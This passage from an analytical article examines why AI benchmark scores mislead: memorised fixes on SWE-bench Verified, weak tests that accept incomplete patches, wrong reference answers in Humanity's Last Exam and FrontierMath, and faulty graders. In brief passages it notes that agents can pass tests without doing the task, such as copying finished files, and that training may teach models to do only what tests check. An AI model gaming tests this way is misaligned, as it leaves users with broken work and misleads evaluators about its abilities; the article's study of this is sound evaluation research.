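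They then tested whether familiarity affected scores by disguising the codebases. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, while checking that the bug itself remained. All four models did worse:

| Model | Original | Disguised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
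| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |

Most of the drop came from renaming, which by itself lowered the scores of the three models tested on the full benchmark by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the descriptions had little effect.

The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model passed 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the model passed so few tasks to begin with. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes when the tasks were disguised. The same proportional loss here would be only about 5 tasks, which chance could easily hide.

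Even if familiarity explains the whole drop, much of that familiarity may be legitimate. A programmer who had worked on Django for years would also struggle if somebody renamed everything in it, but knowing Django is still a real advantage. The results don't separate this kind of knowledge from memory of particular fixes, or faulty tasks from sound ones. They also give no sign that higher scores come from relying more on familiar code. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the highest score and lost the least, although it also explored the disguised codebases much more than GPT-5.4-mini did.

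### A score above the ceiling

The most direct challenge to OpenAI's reading comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Its system card (a report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The new score is about 10 points above the supposed ceiling of 83.6%. Mythos Preview must have passed about 51 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's auditors had judged faulty, even if it passed all 418 others.

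Either the model remembered a great deal or many of these tasks can be passed without memory. Anthropic argues that memory is not the main explanation for the improvement. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. Identical code counted as evidence if it could have been written another way, and so did distinctive comments. Anthropic instructed the Claude model to ignore similarities that any competent solver would produce. It also ran a separate check for copied comments.

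Anthropic then removed a task for all the models if any model's attempt at it looked memorised. At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of the three benchmarks it examined, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Mythos Preview also improved on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which do not appear in any training data.

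These results make wholesale copying an unlikely explanation for most of the gain. They are weaker evidence against the kind of memory that matters on faulty tasks, because a model that remembers only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the patch itself, and the result may not look copied. Anthropic was also testing its own model, with another of its models as the auditor, and it acknowledges some signs of memorisation. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions from the original fix. When Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back, Mythos Preview's pass rate held steady while the older models' rates fell, which Anthropic says is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

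A better test would compare the models on only the 418 tasks left after removing the 82 faulty ones. If most of the gain disappeared, it must have come from the faulty tasks. If it remained, the faulty tasks could not be the main explanation, although memory might still have helped on the others. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks, so other researchers cannot make this comparison.

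## Tests that accept incomplete work

Even without the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, SWE-bench Verified would still have tests that check only part of what a task requires. An incomplete patch can pass these tests and raise the score.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. One of its functions fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, and the task is to make it handle missing values. An IBM agent wrote a patch that deletes the gaps from each list separately, then reports an error if the lists differ in length. If the *x* values were 1, 2 and a gap, and the *y* values were 3, 5 and 7, the patch would have two *x* values and three *y* values left, so it would report an error. The patch passed because the original test uses only data with gaps in both *x* and *y*.

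### How weak tests get into a benchmark

Programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes. The tests didn't need to catch every wrong fix, because the programmers knew the code, and colleagues normally read a change before accepting it. SWE-bench uses the same tests as the only check on models' patches, which nobody has read, and models can make mistakes that the programmers never thought of.

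The benchmark also runs only the test files that the original change modified, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*). In one Django task, an agent had to make the framework save session data (what a website remembers about a visitor) in an older format under a certain setting. Its patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed an existing test in another file, apparently because Django's function for reading the older format couldn't read the result.

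A third weakness is in the program that reads test results from a log. When a test's entry ran over two lines, this program could read a comment as the test's name. UTBoost's corrections changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also showed that 79 patches had wrongly counted as passes.

OpenAI's 2026 audit probably missed most of these faults because it examined failed tasks, and weak tests make a task easier to pass. OpenAI's 2024 review could also have missed them, because reviewers rated whether the tests would reject valid solutions but not whether they would accept invalid ones.

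### Testing the passing patches again

The first studies to re-examine passing patches looked at agents from 2024, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined patches that GPT-4 had written for the original SWE-bench. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), they read 251 patches and found that 12.75% were incorrect but had passed. They then built a new benchmark from issues too recent for the models to have seen in training, which dealt with leaked solutions, but weak tests were still a problem.

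Wang and colleagues re-examined all 877 passing patches from three late-2024 agents on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each project's full set of tests, and 68 of the patches failed. They then used PatchDiff, in which a language model writes tests meant to reveal differences in behavior between a patch and the reference solution. It found differences for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

A patch can differ from the reference solution and still be correct. Wang and colleagues checked 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, because the task descriptions didn't specify the relevant behaviour. In one of these tasks, the plotting library matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure for later use. An agent's patch stopped the crash but left the reloaded figure without its canvas, the object on which matplotlib draws, whereas the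 reference solution kept the canvas available. The user hadn't said whether the reloaded figure should have a canvas, so the patch is unmarkable in the strict sense.

Wang and colleagues estimated from the 22 incorrect patches that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which had inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, about 31% of passing patches would be wrong.

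Only 6 of the 22 were incomplete fixes. Another 11 solved the reported problem but broke something else. For example, SymPy sometimes raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. One agent's patch turned off the check under the setting that caused the error, so SymPy would then accept imaginary coordinates under that setting.

For UTBoost, GPT-4o wrote extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case where a patch and the reference solution gave different results. They found weak tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The new tests and the log corrections together exposed 169 patches from 45 agents that had wrongly passed. The leading agent, from Amazon, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the second-place agent.

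In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly for gaps in the tests. They had a language model write tests for code around the fix that the existing tests didn't run. The model then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new tests on patches from the 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, and ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches for comparison.

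| Tests | Agents | Passing patches re-tested | Rejected | Average fall in score | Changes in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full project tests (Wang and colleagues) | 3 from late 2024 | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 4.5 points | None |
| UTBoost | 45 from December 2024 | 584 on the 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 (15.7%) | About 0.8 points, with log corrections | 11 of 45, with log corrections |
| UTBoost, run again for SWE-ABS | 30 from December 2025 | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points | 24 of 30 |
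| SWE-ABS | 30 from December 2025 | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points | 30 of 30 |

SWE-ABS rejected about 20 times as many of the same patches as UTBoost, so a measured rate of false acceptance depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers look for faulty patches. The number of rank changes is not very informative, since many entries score so close together that an average fall of 0.7 points moved 24 of them. More notably, the leading entry fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the SWE-ABS tests, and from first place to fifth.

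Some of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected may be acceptable. SWE-ABS found that its new tests for 53 tasks required details of the reference solution, and corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15%, and the average fall to 11.2 points.

Even a reasonable test can enforce a debatable requirement. One task asks Django to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test uses a text password, so 25 patches passed it without converting other kinds of password to text. They fail an added test that uses a numeric password. This is a real weakness in the patches, but the task description never mentions numeric passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call the case undecided.

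The SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by a similar amount, 16.5 points on average, on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. At least one agent had passed each of these tasks, so the drop across the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

### What maintainers would accept

Instead of writing more tests, METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and asked them to accept it or request changes as they would in their normal work.

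The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted 68%, although the projects had merged all of them. METR used this rate as a baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 points lower than under automatic marking, and the maintainers would have merged only about half of the passing patches.

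Only some of the other half are false acceptances. Maintainers gave their main reason for each rejection, and METR sorted the reasons into failures of core functionality, damage to other code, and poor code quality, leaving a few uncategorised. Patches in the first two groups should not have passed. A patch rejected for code quality may do what the task required, but in a long-winded way or without following the project's conventions. METR also notes that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as human programmers normally would, and that better prompting might fix many of the quality problems.

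METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automatic tests. In a check of 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, only one task had any valid patches. That is fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and 27 tasks are too few to settle the disagreement.

### Tests written for a benchmark

Weak tests also occur in benchmarks whose makers write the tests themselves. Terminal-Bench 2.0 measures how well AI agents complete tasks on a computer's command line. Its makers spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had an agent try to cheat on every one. Independent auditors later gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. Fourteen tasks got a 3 and one got a 2.

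The auditor then checked these 15 tasks by hand and confirmed problems in ten. Of the other five, two had adequate tests and three required expertise that the auditor didn't have. In the lowest-rated task, an agent must find lost changes to a website and merge them into its main version. Copies of the finished files are available in another folder, and the tests check only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying them without merging anything. In another task, the reference solution breaks the instructions by accepting some badly formed internet addresses, and the tests don't include any of them.

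One person did this audit, using the model's ratings to choose which tasks to check most closely. The auditor also had a fellowship at a company that makes automated auditing tools. More importantly for scores, the audit found tests that could pass bad work but did not measure how often agents had taken advantage of them.

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found a similar fault in TheAgentCompany, an office-work benchmark. One task requires an agent to tell managers the total cost of some equipment and whether their budget covers it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies that gave the right totals but omitted the budget decision or got it backwards, and the grader gave them full marks.

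False acceptance is much rarer when the tests are designed to catch wrong answers. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 passing repairs to programming-contest solutions to LeetCode's full set of hidden tests, and only 4 (1.85%) failed. The paper's explanation is that a model repairing a nearly correct program has fewer chances to introduce an error that the tests would miss. The rates found on SWE-bench therefore may not apply to other coding benchmarks.

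### Whether newer models pass more incomplete work

False acceptances don't affect the rise in a score if they add the same number of points at both dates. But the studies above measure the share of *passing* patches that are wrong, and if that share stays constant, the undeserved points grow with the score. If a score rises from 40% to 60% and the share is 20% at both dates, the undeserved points increase from 8 to 12, and the real rise is 16 points instead of 20. This requires incorrect work to have become more likely to pass. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, 8 of the first model's 68 incorrect attempts pass (12%), compared with 12 of the second model's 52 (23%).

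Tidier but still incomplete patches could be enough to raise scores, as with the cache task from SWE-Bench Pro. Training could contribute too, because rewarding a model for passing similar tests may teach it to do only what the tests check. The SWE-ABS study suggests this as a reason for the shallow fixes it found, but did not test it.

A small rise in scores could come entirely from a modest increase in the share of passing patches that are wrong. If that share was 20% when the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.9%, an increase to 26% would account for the whole six-month rise to 80.9%. For wrong patches to account for a rise from 20% to 80%, at least 75% of the later passes would have to be wrong, and none of these studies estimated a share near that high.

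METR's study is the most direct comparison of model generations, and it does not establish that the share has increased. The gap between automatic marking and the maintainers' decisions grew by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap narrowed on scikit-learn.

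Even if the gap was widening, newer models' passing patches may have been no worse than older models'. METR's sample included 30 passing patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap in points would have roughly doubled even if the maintainers had rejected the same share from each model.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches do not suggest that functional errors made up a growing share of the passes. Maintainers rejected more patches that had passed the tests for faulty functionality from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the newer model also passed many more tasks. The next model, Claude Opus 4, improved mainly by producing fewer patches that failed the tests and more that had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality of the patches.

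The UTBoost tests allow a rough comparison over a longer period. With the log corrections, they lowered the scores of the ten leading agents from December 2024 by an average of almost 1 point. A year later, they lowered the scores of the 30 leading entries by 0.7 points. But the researchers found the weak tests by looking at mistakes in the older agents' patches, so the new tests may miss different mistakes by newer models.

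Wang and colleagues' 11% for late 2024 and SWE-ABS's 20% for late 2025 are not evidence of an increase, because the two studies used different tests. Within SWE-ABS, three of the top five entries have dates in their names. The new tests rejected about 17% of the passing patches from the July 2025 entry, 20% from the September one and 16% from the November one. These rates show no steady increase, but the entries used different agents, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of newer models.

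*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on tasks from a smaller version of SWE-bench that both models in each pair had passed. The later models passed more tasks overall, but their patches were not consistently better or worse in maintainability, security or speed. Sun and colleagues did not check whether the patches were complete, so the comparison does not show whether false acceptance has increased among models released in 2026.

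## Wrong reference answers and the jump when they are corrected

If an exact-answer benchmark has a wrong reference answer, correct answers are marked wrong, and strong models score too low until somebody notices and the makers fix it. The same models' scores then jump, and anyone comparing an old score with a new one may mistake the jump for progress.

### Which models lose points

In the earlier example, the benchmark's stored answer for the number of primes below 30 is 9, but the correct count is 10. A model that can count primes loses the point because of this mistake, while a model that can't would probably have missed it anyway.

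The grader fault that Epoch AI corrected on FrontierMath in January 2026 had a similar effect. Only GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved the affected problem, so the fault had not changed the other models' scores.

A model can also pass a question with a wrong stored answer by making the same mistake as the question's author. For example, both might forget that 2 is prime and count nine primes below 30 instead of ten. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's stored answers contain mistakes like this, and an early model makes the same mistake on 30% of those questions while a later model does so on only 5%. The later model scores 2.5 points lower on those questions because it makes fewer mistakes. Shared mistakes therefore tend to raise the weaker model's score more, which hides part of the later model's gain.

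A model that saw the reference answers in training can also gain points by repeating the wrong ones, so agreement with wrong answers can be a sign of contamination. If a later model has memorized more of them, its score rises even though it is no better at solving the questions. It would then lose those points when the benchmark's makers corrected the answers.

The answer format determines how often a model matches a wrong reference answer by luck. With four options, a model that guesses will choose the wrong reference answer a quarter of the time. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a benchmark that almost rules this out, because the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. On a benchmark like that, a wrong reference answer almost always lowers the score of a model that can solve the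 problem.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models got wrong, which made wrong stored answers more common. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong stored answers, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong stored answers rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers were unlikely to catch every wrong stored answer, since they did not have to fully check a question writer's explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

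In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, had experts check the text-only chemistry and biology questions and reported that published research directly contradicted the stored answers to 29% of them (±3.7 points). One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of Earth's matter in 2002. The stored answer was oganesson, an artificial element; scientists have made only a handful of its atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published lists of the Earth's noble gases.

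The benchmark's makers then checked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Most of the difference from FutureHouse's estimate seems to come from how many experts must object before a question is counted. When the makers counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, their figure rose to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range. The two checks also covered slightly different subjects. Both figures measure disagreement, so some of the disputed answers may be correct.

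Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143 that looked repairable. For each revision, two groups of experts separately proposed corrections, and the team's experts settled on the final version. The remaining 689 questions stayed in the benchmark, labeled as having uncertain validity.

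In one revised question, a patient had complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's movements. The original reference answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve begins, so a medical student could have answered correctly and been marked wrong.

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models and put the average gain from the corrections at 7 to 10 points overall, and at 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. They give detailed results for seven of the models:

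| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
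| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These results also let us estimate how much of the test had faults that affected scores. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the corrected questions and 7.8 points overall, which is what we would expect if the corrected questions made up 26% of the test. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The revised questions make up 46% of the benchmark, but many revisions changed only the author's explanation, which doesn't affect the score.

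If the share is 26%, most of these models scored higher on the corrected questions than on the rest. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, passed 43% of the corrected questions and about 24% of the others. The filter could explain this, because it admitted sound questions only if they were hard but could admit easy questions if their stored answers were wrong. Wrong stored answers among the 689 uncertain questions might also be lowering scores on the rest.

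Some of the corrections may themselves be wrong. Models helped find faults and suggest repairs, so if the experts sometimes accepted a model's mistake, the new scores would be too high. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' answers as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. They also work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, but that model gained less overall than most of the others.

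The table includes two successive models from one developer, so it shows how much the faulty questions added to a rise between models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9.0 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the original test and 8.0 points higher on the corrected one. On the faulty questions, its pass rate before the correction was 5.8 points higher than Opus 4.5's, which contributed about 1.5 points to the original rise. The corrected versions of those questions contributed about half a point. Wrong reference answers and faulty wording therefore enlarged the rise slightly, but most of it came from other questions.

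### When the grader is wrong

A correct stored answer doesn't help if the grader fails to recognise it in another form. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 competition mathematics problems. Its makers trained a language model, Omni-Judge, to decide whether a response matches the stored answer.

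A mathematician first read every problem twice, editing 647 problem statements and labelling 247 problems as unsuitable for this kind of marking. Some required a proof, which a grader that compares only final answers cannot assess. Others depended on a picture that the benchmark did not include. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with a picture, GPT-5 responded that necessary information was missing, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of those responses wrong.

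Ballon and colleagues then had two graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, mark five models' answers to the other 4,181 problems:

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |

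Both graders marked the same answers, but Gemini 3 Pro ranked third with the other grader and first with GPT-5 mini. On the hardest quarter of the problems, GPT-5 mini scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points higher than the other grader did, and Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points lower.

To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Fourteen involved faults in the benchmark. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it didn't recognise equivalent answers. In one problem, the reference answer for the height of a cone was 1/2 + √93/6 inches, and Omni-Judge marked GPT-5 wrong for writing the same number as (3 + √93)/6 inches.

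GPT-5 mini is better at recognising equivalent answers, but it can still mark a correct answer wrong when the stored answer is wrong. Another problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The stored answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 found a formula that covers all the solutions. GPT-5 mini compared it with the stored list, as instructed, and marked it wrong. Omni-Judge marked it correct, but only because it mistakenly treated the formula and the list as equivalent.

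A benchmark score can rise over time because developers changed the grader between measurements. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini would have added 6.5 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score with no change in its answers. A model could also gain points under a weak grader by writing its answers in the form the grader expects, without solving any more problems.

The benchmark also had at least one problem that a model could solve only with outside knowledge. It asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in any problem at a November 2023 mathematics tournament. GPT-5 correctly answered 22. Ballon and colleagues took this as a sign that the tournament's problems may have leaked into GPT-5's training data.

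Wrong answers were a familiar problem before any of these benchmarks existed. Ballon and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Edwin Chen that reported errors in 36% of HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible ending to a short description. They also cite Gema and colleagues, who found faulty questions and answers in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers had used for years to compare models' academic knowledge. When Besiroglu and colleagues announced FrontierMath, they compared its error rate with that of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was central to progress in image recognition, but FrontierMath's error rate turned out to be higher than the comparison suggested.

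### How the FrontierMath count grew

More than 60 mathematicians helped to create FrontierMath, and others reviewed each problem. Besiroglu and colleagues also had a random sample reviewed again, and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Later estimates were higher:

| Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | About 5% | Second reviews of a random sample |
| October 2025 | 7% at release, with 2% known and uncorrected | Epoch AI's estimate for the original release, and errors found since |
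| May 2026 | About 33% | Problems flagged in a review with AI assistance |
| June 2026 | 42% | Problems corrected or removed |

The October figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which allowed for an error rate of 10% to be safe. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch then had people check the problems before publishing a new version.

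FrontierMath originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the lower tiers and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, and most of these could be fixed. The share in Tier 4 was slightly lower, at 38%.

A fault in a problem can go unnoticed, as happened with the public problem PLD1. An error in its statement made the answer different from the one its author had intended. Epoch AI later realised that several models had given 281718171540, the right answer to the problem as written. They were very unlikely to have all guessed the same 12-digit number. Epoch corrected the statement but didn't change the old scores, because the public problems only serve as examples.

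Wrong reference answers may also have misled Epoch about what models could do. In the autumn of 2025, it did 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3. The model solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

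Epoch cautiously concluded that even repeated runs of all the models available at the time would solve less than 70% of the problems, and that about 20% were probably sound but out of reach. A problem with a wrong stored answer would also look out of reach, because a correct answer would be marked wrong on every attempt. By then, models had between them solved 57% of the private problems in these tiers, and Epoch later corrected or removed 43% of all the problems there. If the models had solved only sound problems, these two groups would account for every problem, leaving no sound ones out of reach. The models had probably passed some faulty problems too, so some sound ones probably remained unsolved, but allowing for only 10% of the problems to be faulty was clearly too little.

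### The same system on both versions

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose "across the board" on the corrected version of FrontierMath. To measure how much of a jump comes from the corrections, we need the same model's score on both versions. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives such pairs for GPT-5.5 and for Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research. Digital Applied is a consultancy and took its new scores from a separate leaderboard, so its figures are less reliable than Epoch's own. Most of the figures do correspond to whole numbers of problems, out of 48 private problems in the old Tier 4 and 41 in the new one.

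The table compares each new score with the highest score that the changes to the test alone could have produced. Both middle columns assume that the system solved the same unchanged problems both times. The first also assumes that it had failed all 7 removed problems, and the second also assumes that it went from failing all 12 corrected problems to passing them all.

| System | Old score | Highest possible from removals | Highest possible from removals and corrections | New score |
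|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 17 of 41 (41.5%) | 29 of 41 (70.7%) | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (47.9%) | 23 of 41 (56.1%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) | 31 of 41 (75.6%) |

Removing problems could therefore have added at most 6 points to GPT-5.5's score and 8 points to the Google system's, so most of each jump must have had another cause.

The corrections are a good explanation for the Google system's jump. If it failed all the faulty problems on the old test, its 23 passes came from the 29 sound ones, a rate of 79%. At that rate, we would expect it to pass about 32 of the 41 problems on the new test, and it passed 31.

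GPT-5.5's jump is harder to explain. By the same reasoning, it had passed 17 of the 29 sound problems, or 59%, and a similar rate on the corrected ones would keep its new score at about 59%. It scored 72.5%, slightly above the highest score that the changes to the test could have produced. That is 29 of 40, so perhaps one problem went unmarked. Even then, GPT-5.5 must have passed all 12 corrected problems or done better on the unchanged ones.

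Ordinary variation between runs could account for part of this. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total. The corrected problems might also have been easier than the others, as they seem to have been on Humanity's Last Exam. The corrections probably produced much of GPT-5.5's 37-point jump, but Digital Applied goes too far in attributing almost all of it to them.

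### Why 48% and 97.6% don't belong on one curve

The Google system scored 48% on the old Tier 4 in May 2026. In September, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% (40 of 41 problems) on the corrected version. A chart joining these scores would show a rise of almost 50 points in four months.

More than half of that rise appears when we retest the Google system, whose score goes from 48% to 75.6%, or almost 28 points. The remaining 22 points, or 9 problems, are the gap between the Google system and Astra on the same test. That gap is about three times its standard error by Miller's formula, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

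The leading score on the corrected test rose by even less. According to *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, or 36 problems, when the new version came out in June. Astra solved 4 more. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance.

A system could hardly have scored 97.6% on the old test. If correct work failed on all 19 faulty problems, a perfect solver would have passed only 29 of the 48 private ones, or 60%. That ceiling rises to 65% if both public problems were among those that Epoch corrected. The Google system's 48% was already close to this limit. It could probably solve about three quarters of the hardest problems, although its score suggested only half.

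The joined curve also puts the progress in the wrong months. By May, the Google system could already solve most of the corrected problems, and earlier models could probably solve some of them. The old test hid this ability, so all of it appeared at once in June with the new test. The chart would show a sudden acceleration in the summer, even though some of the improvement had happened gradually over the previous year.

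The best remedy is to score every model on the same version, by marking the old answers again or rerunning the models. Epoch did this for a selection of notable models on the new FrontierMath, according to a post collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If an old model is no longer available, a system with scores on both versions can give a rough idea of how much scores shift between them. However, the Google system gained 28 points and GPT-5.5 gained 37, so no single number can convert old scores into new ones.

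The series has another break besides the change of version, because Epoch had raised the token limit for models tenfold in November 2025.

### Could the answers have leaked?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it, so its models could in principle have learned the answers. For Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the original 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch has withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had trained on those solutions, we would expect them to do better on the 28 problems than on the other 20.

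On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did worse on the problems that OpenAI has than on the 20 withheld from it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Epoch AI's earlier *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 18% and 50% for GPT-5.2 Pro. These are not two independent results, because both models attempted the same problems. The withheld problems may be easier, or fewer of them may have been faulty. Testing other developers' models on both groups would help to explain the gap.

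On Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has all 290 private problems but the solutions to only 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the other 53, the reverse of the pattern on Tier 4. Epoch considered neither difference statistically significant, but the comparison on Tiers 1 to 3 isn't very sensitive because the second group is so small. A 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about −5 to +25 points, which is consistent with either a substantial leak or none.

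GPT-5.5's score rose a great deal when Epoch corrected the faulty problems, which is some further evidence that it had not memorised the stored answers. A model that had memorised them would have repeated the wrong ones, passed the faulty problems on the old test and gained little or nothing from the corrections.

Models may still solve some problems through shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Epoch allows models to look up published mathematics, and a shortcut like this could help just as much on problems that OpenAI has never seen.

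### Rankings and the size of a gain

According to *The Epoch Brief*, models ranked similarly on the old and new versions of FrontierMath. If wrong answers had distorted all the scores but left the order intact, the old benchmark would still have been useful for choosing a model. This might help to explain why benchmarks have driven progress despite their flaws. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes computer scientist Moritz Hardt's research into that question and his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

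The earlier formula for splitting a score shows when the order will survive. Suppose model A is better than model B on the sound tasks, but B passes more of the faulty ones. B will come out ahead only if

*b*(*q*<sub>B</sub> − *q*<sub>A</sub>) > (1 − *b*)(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)

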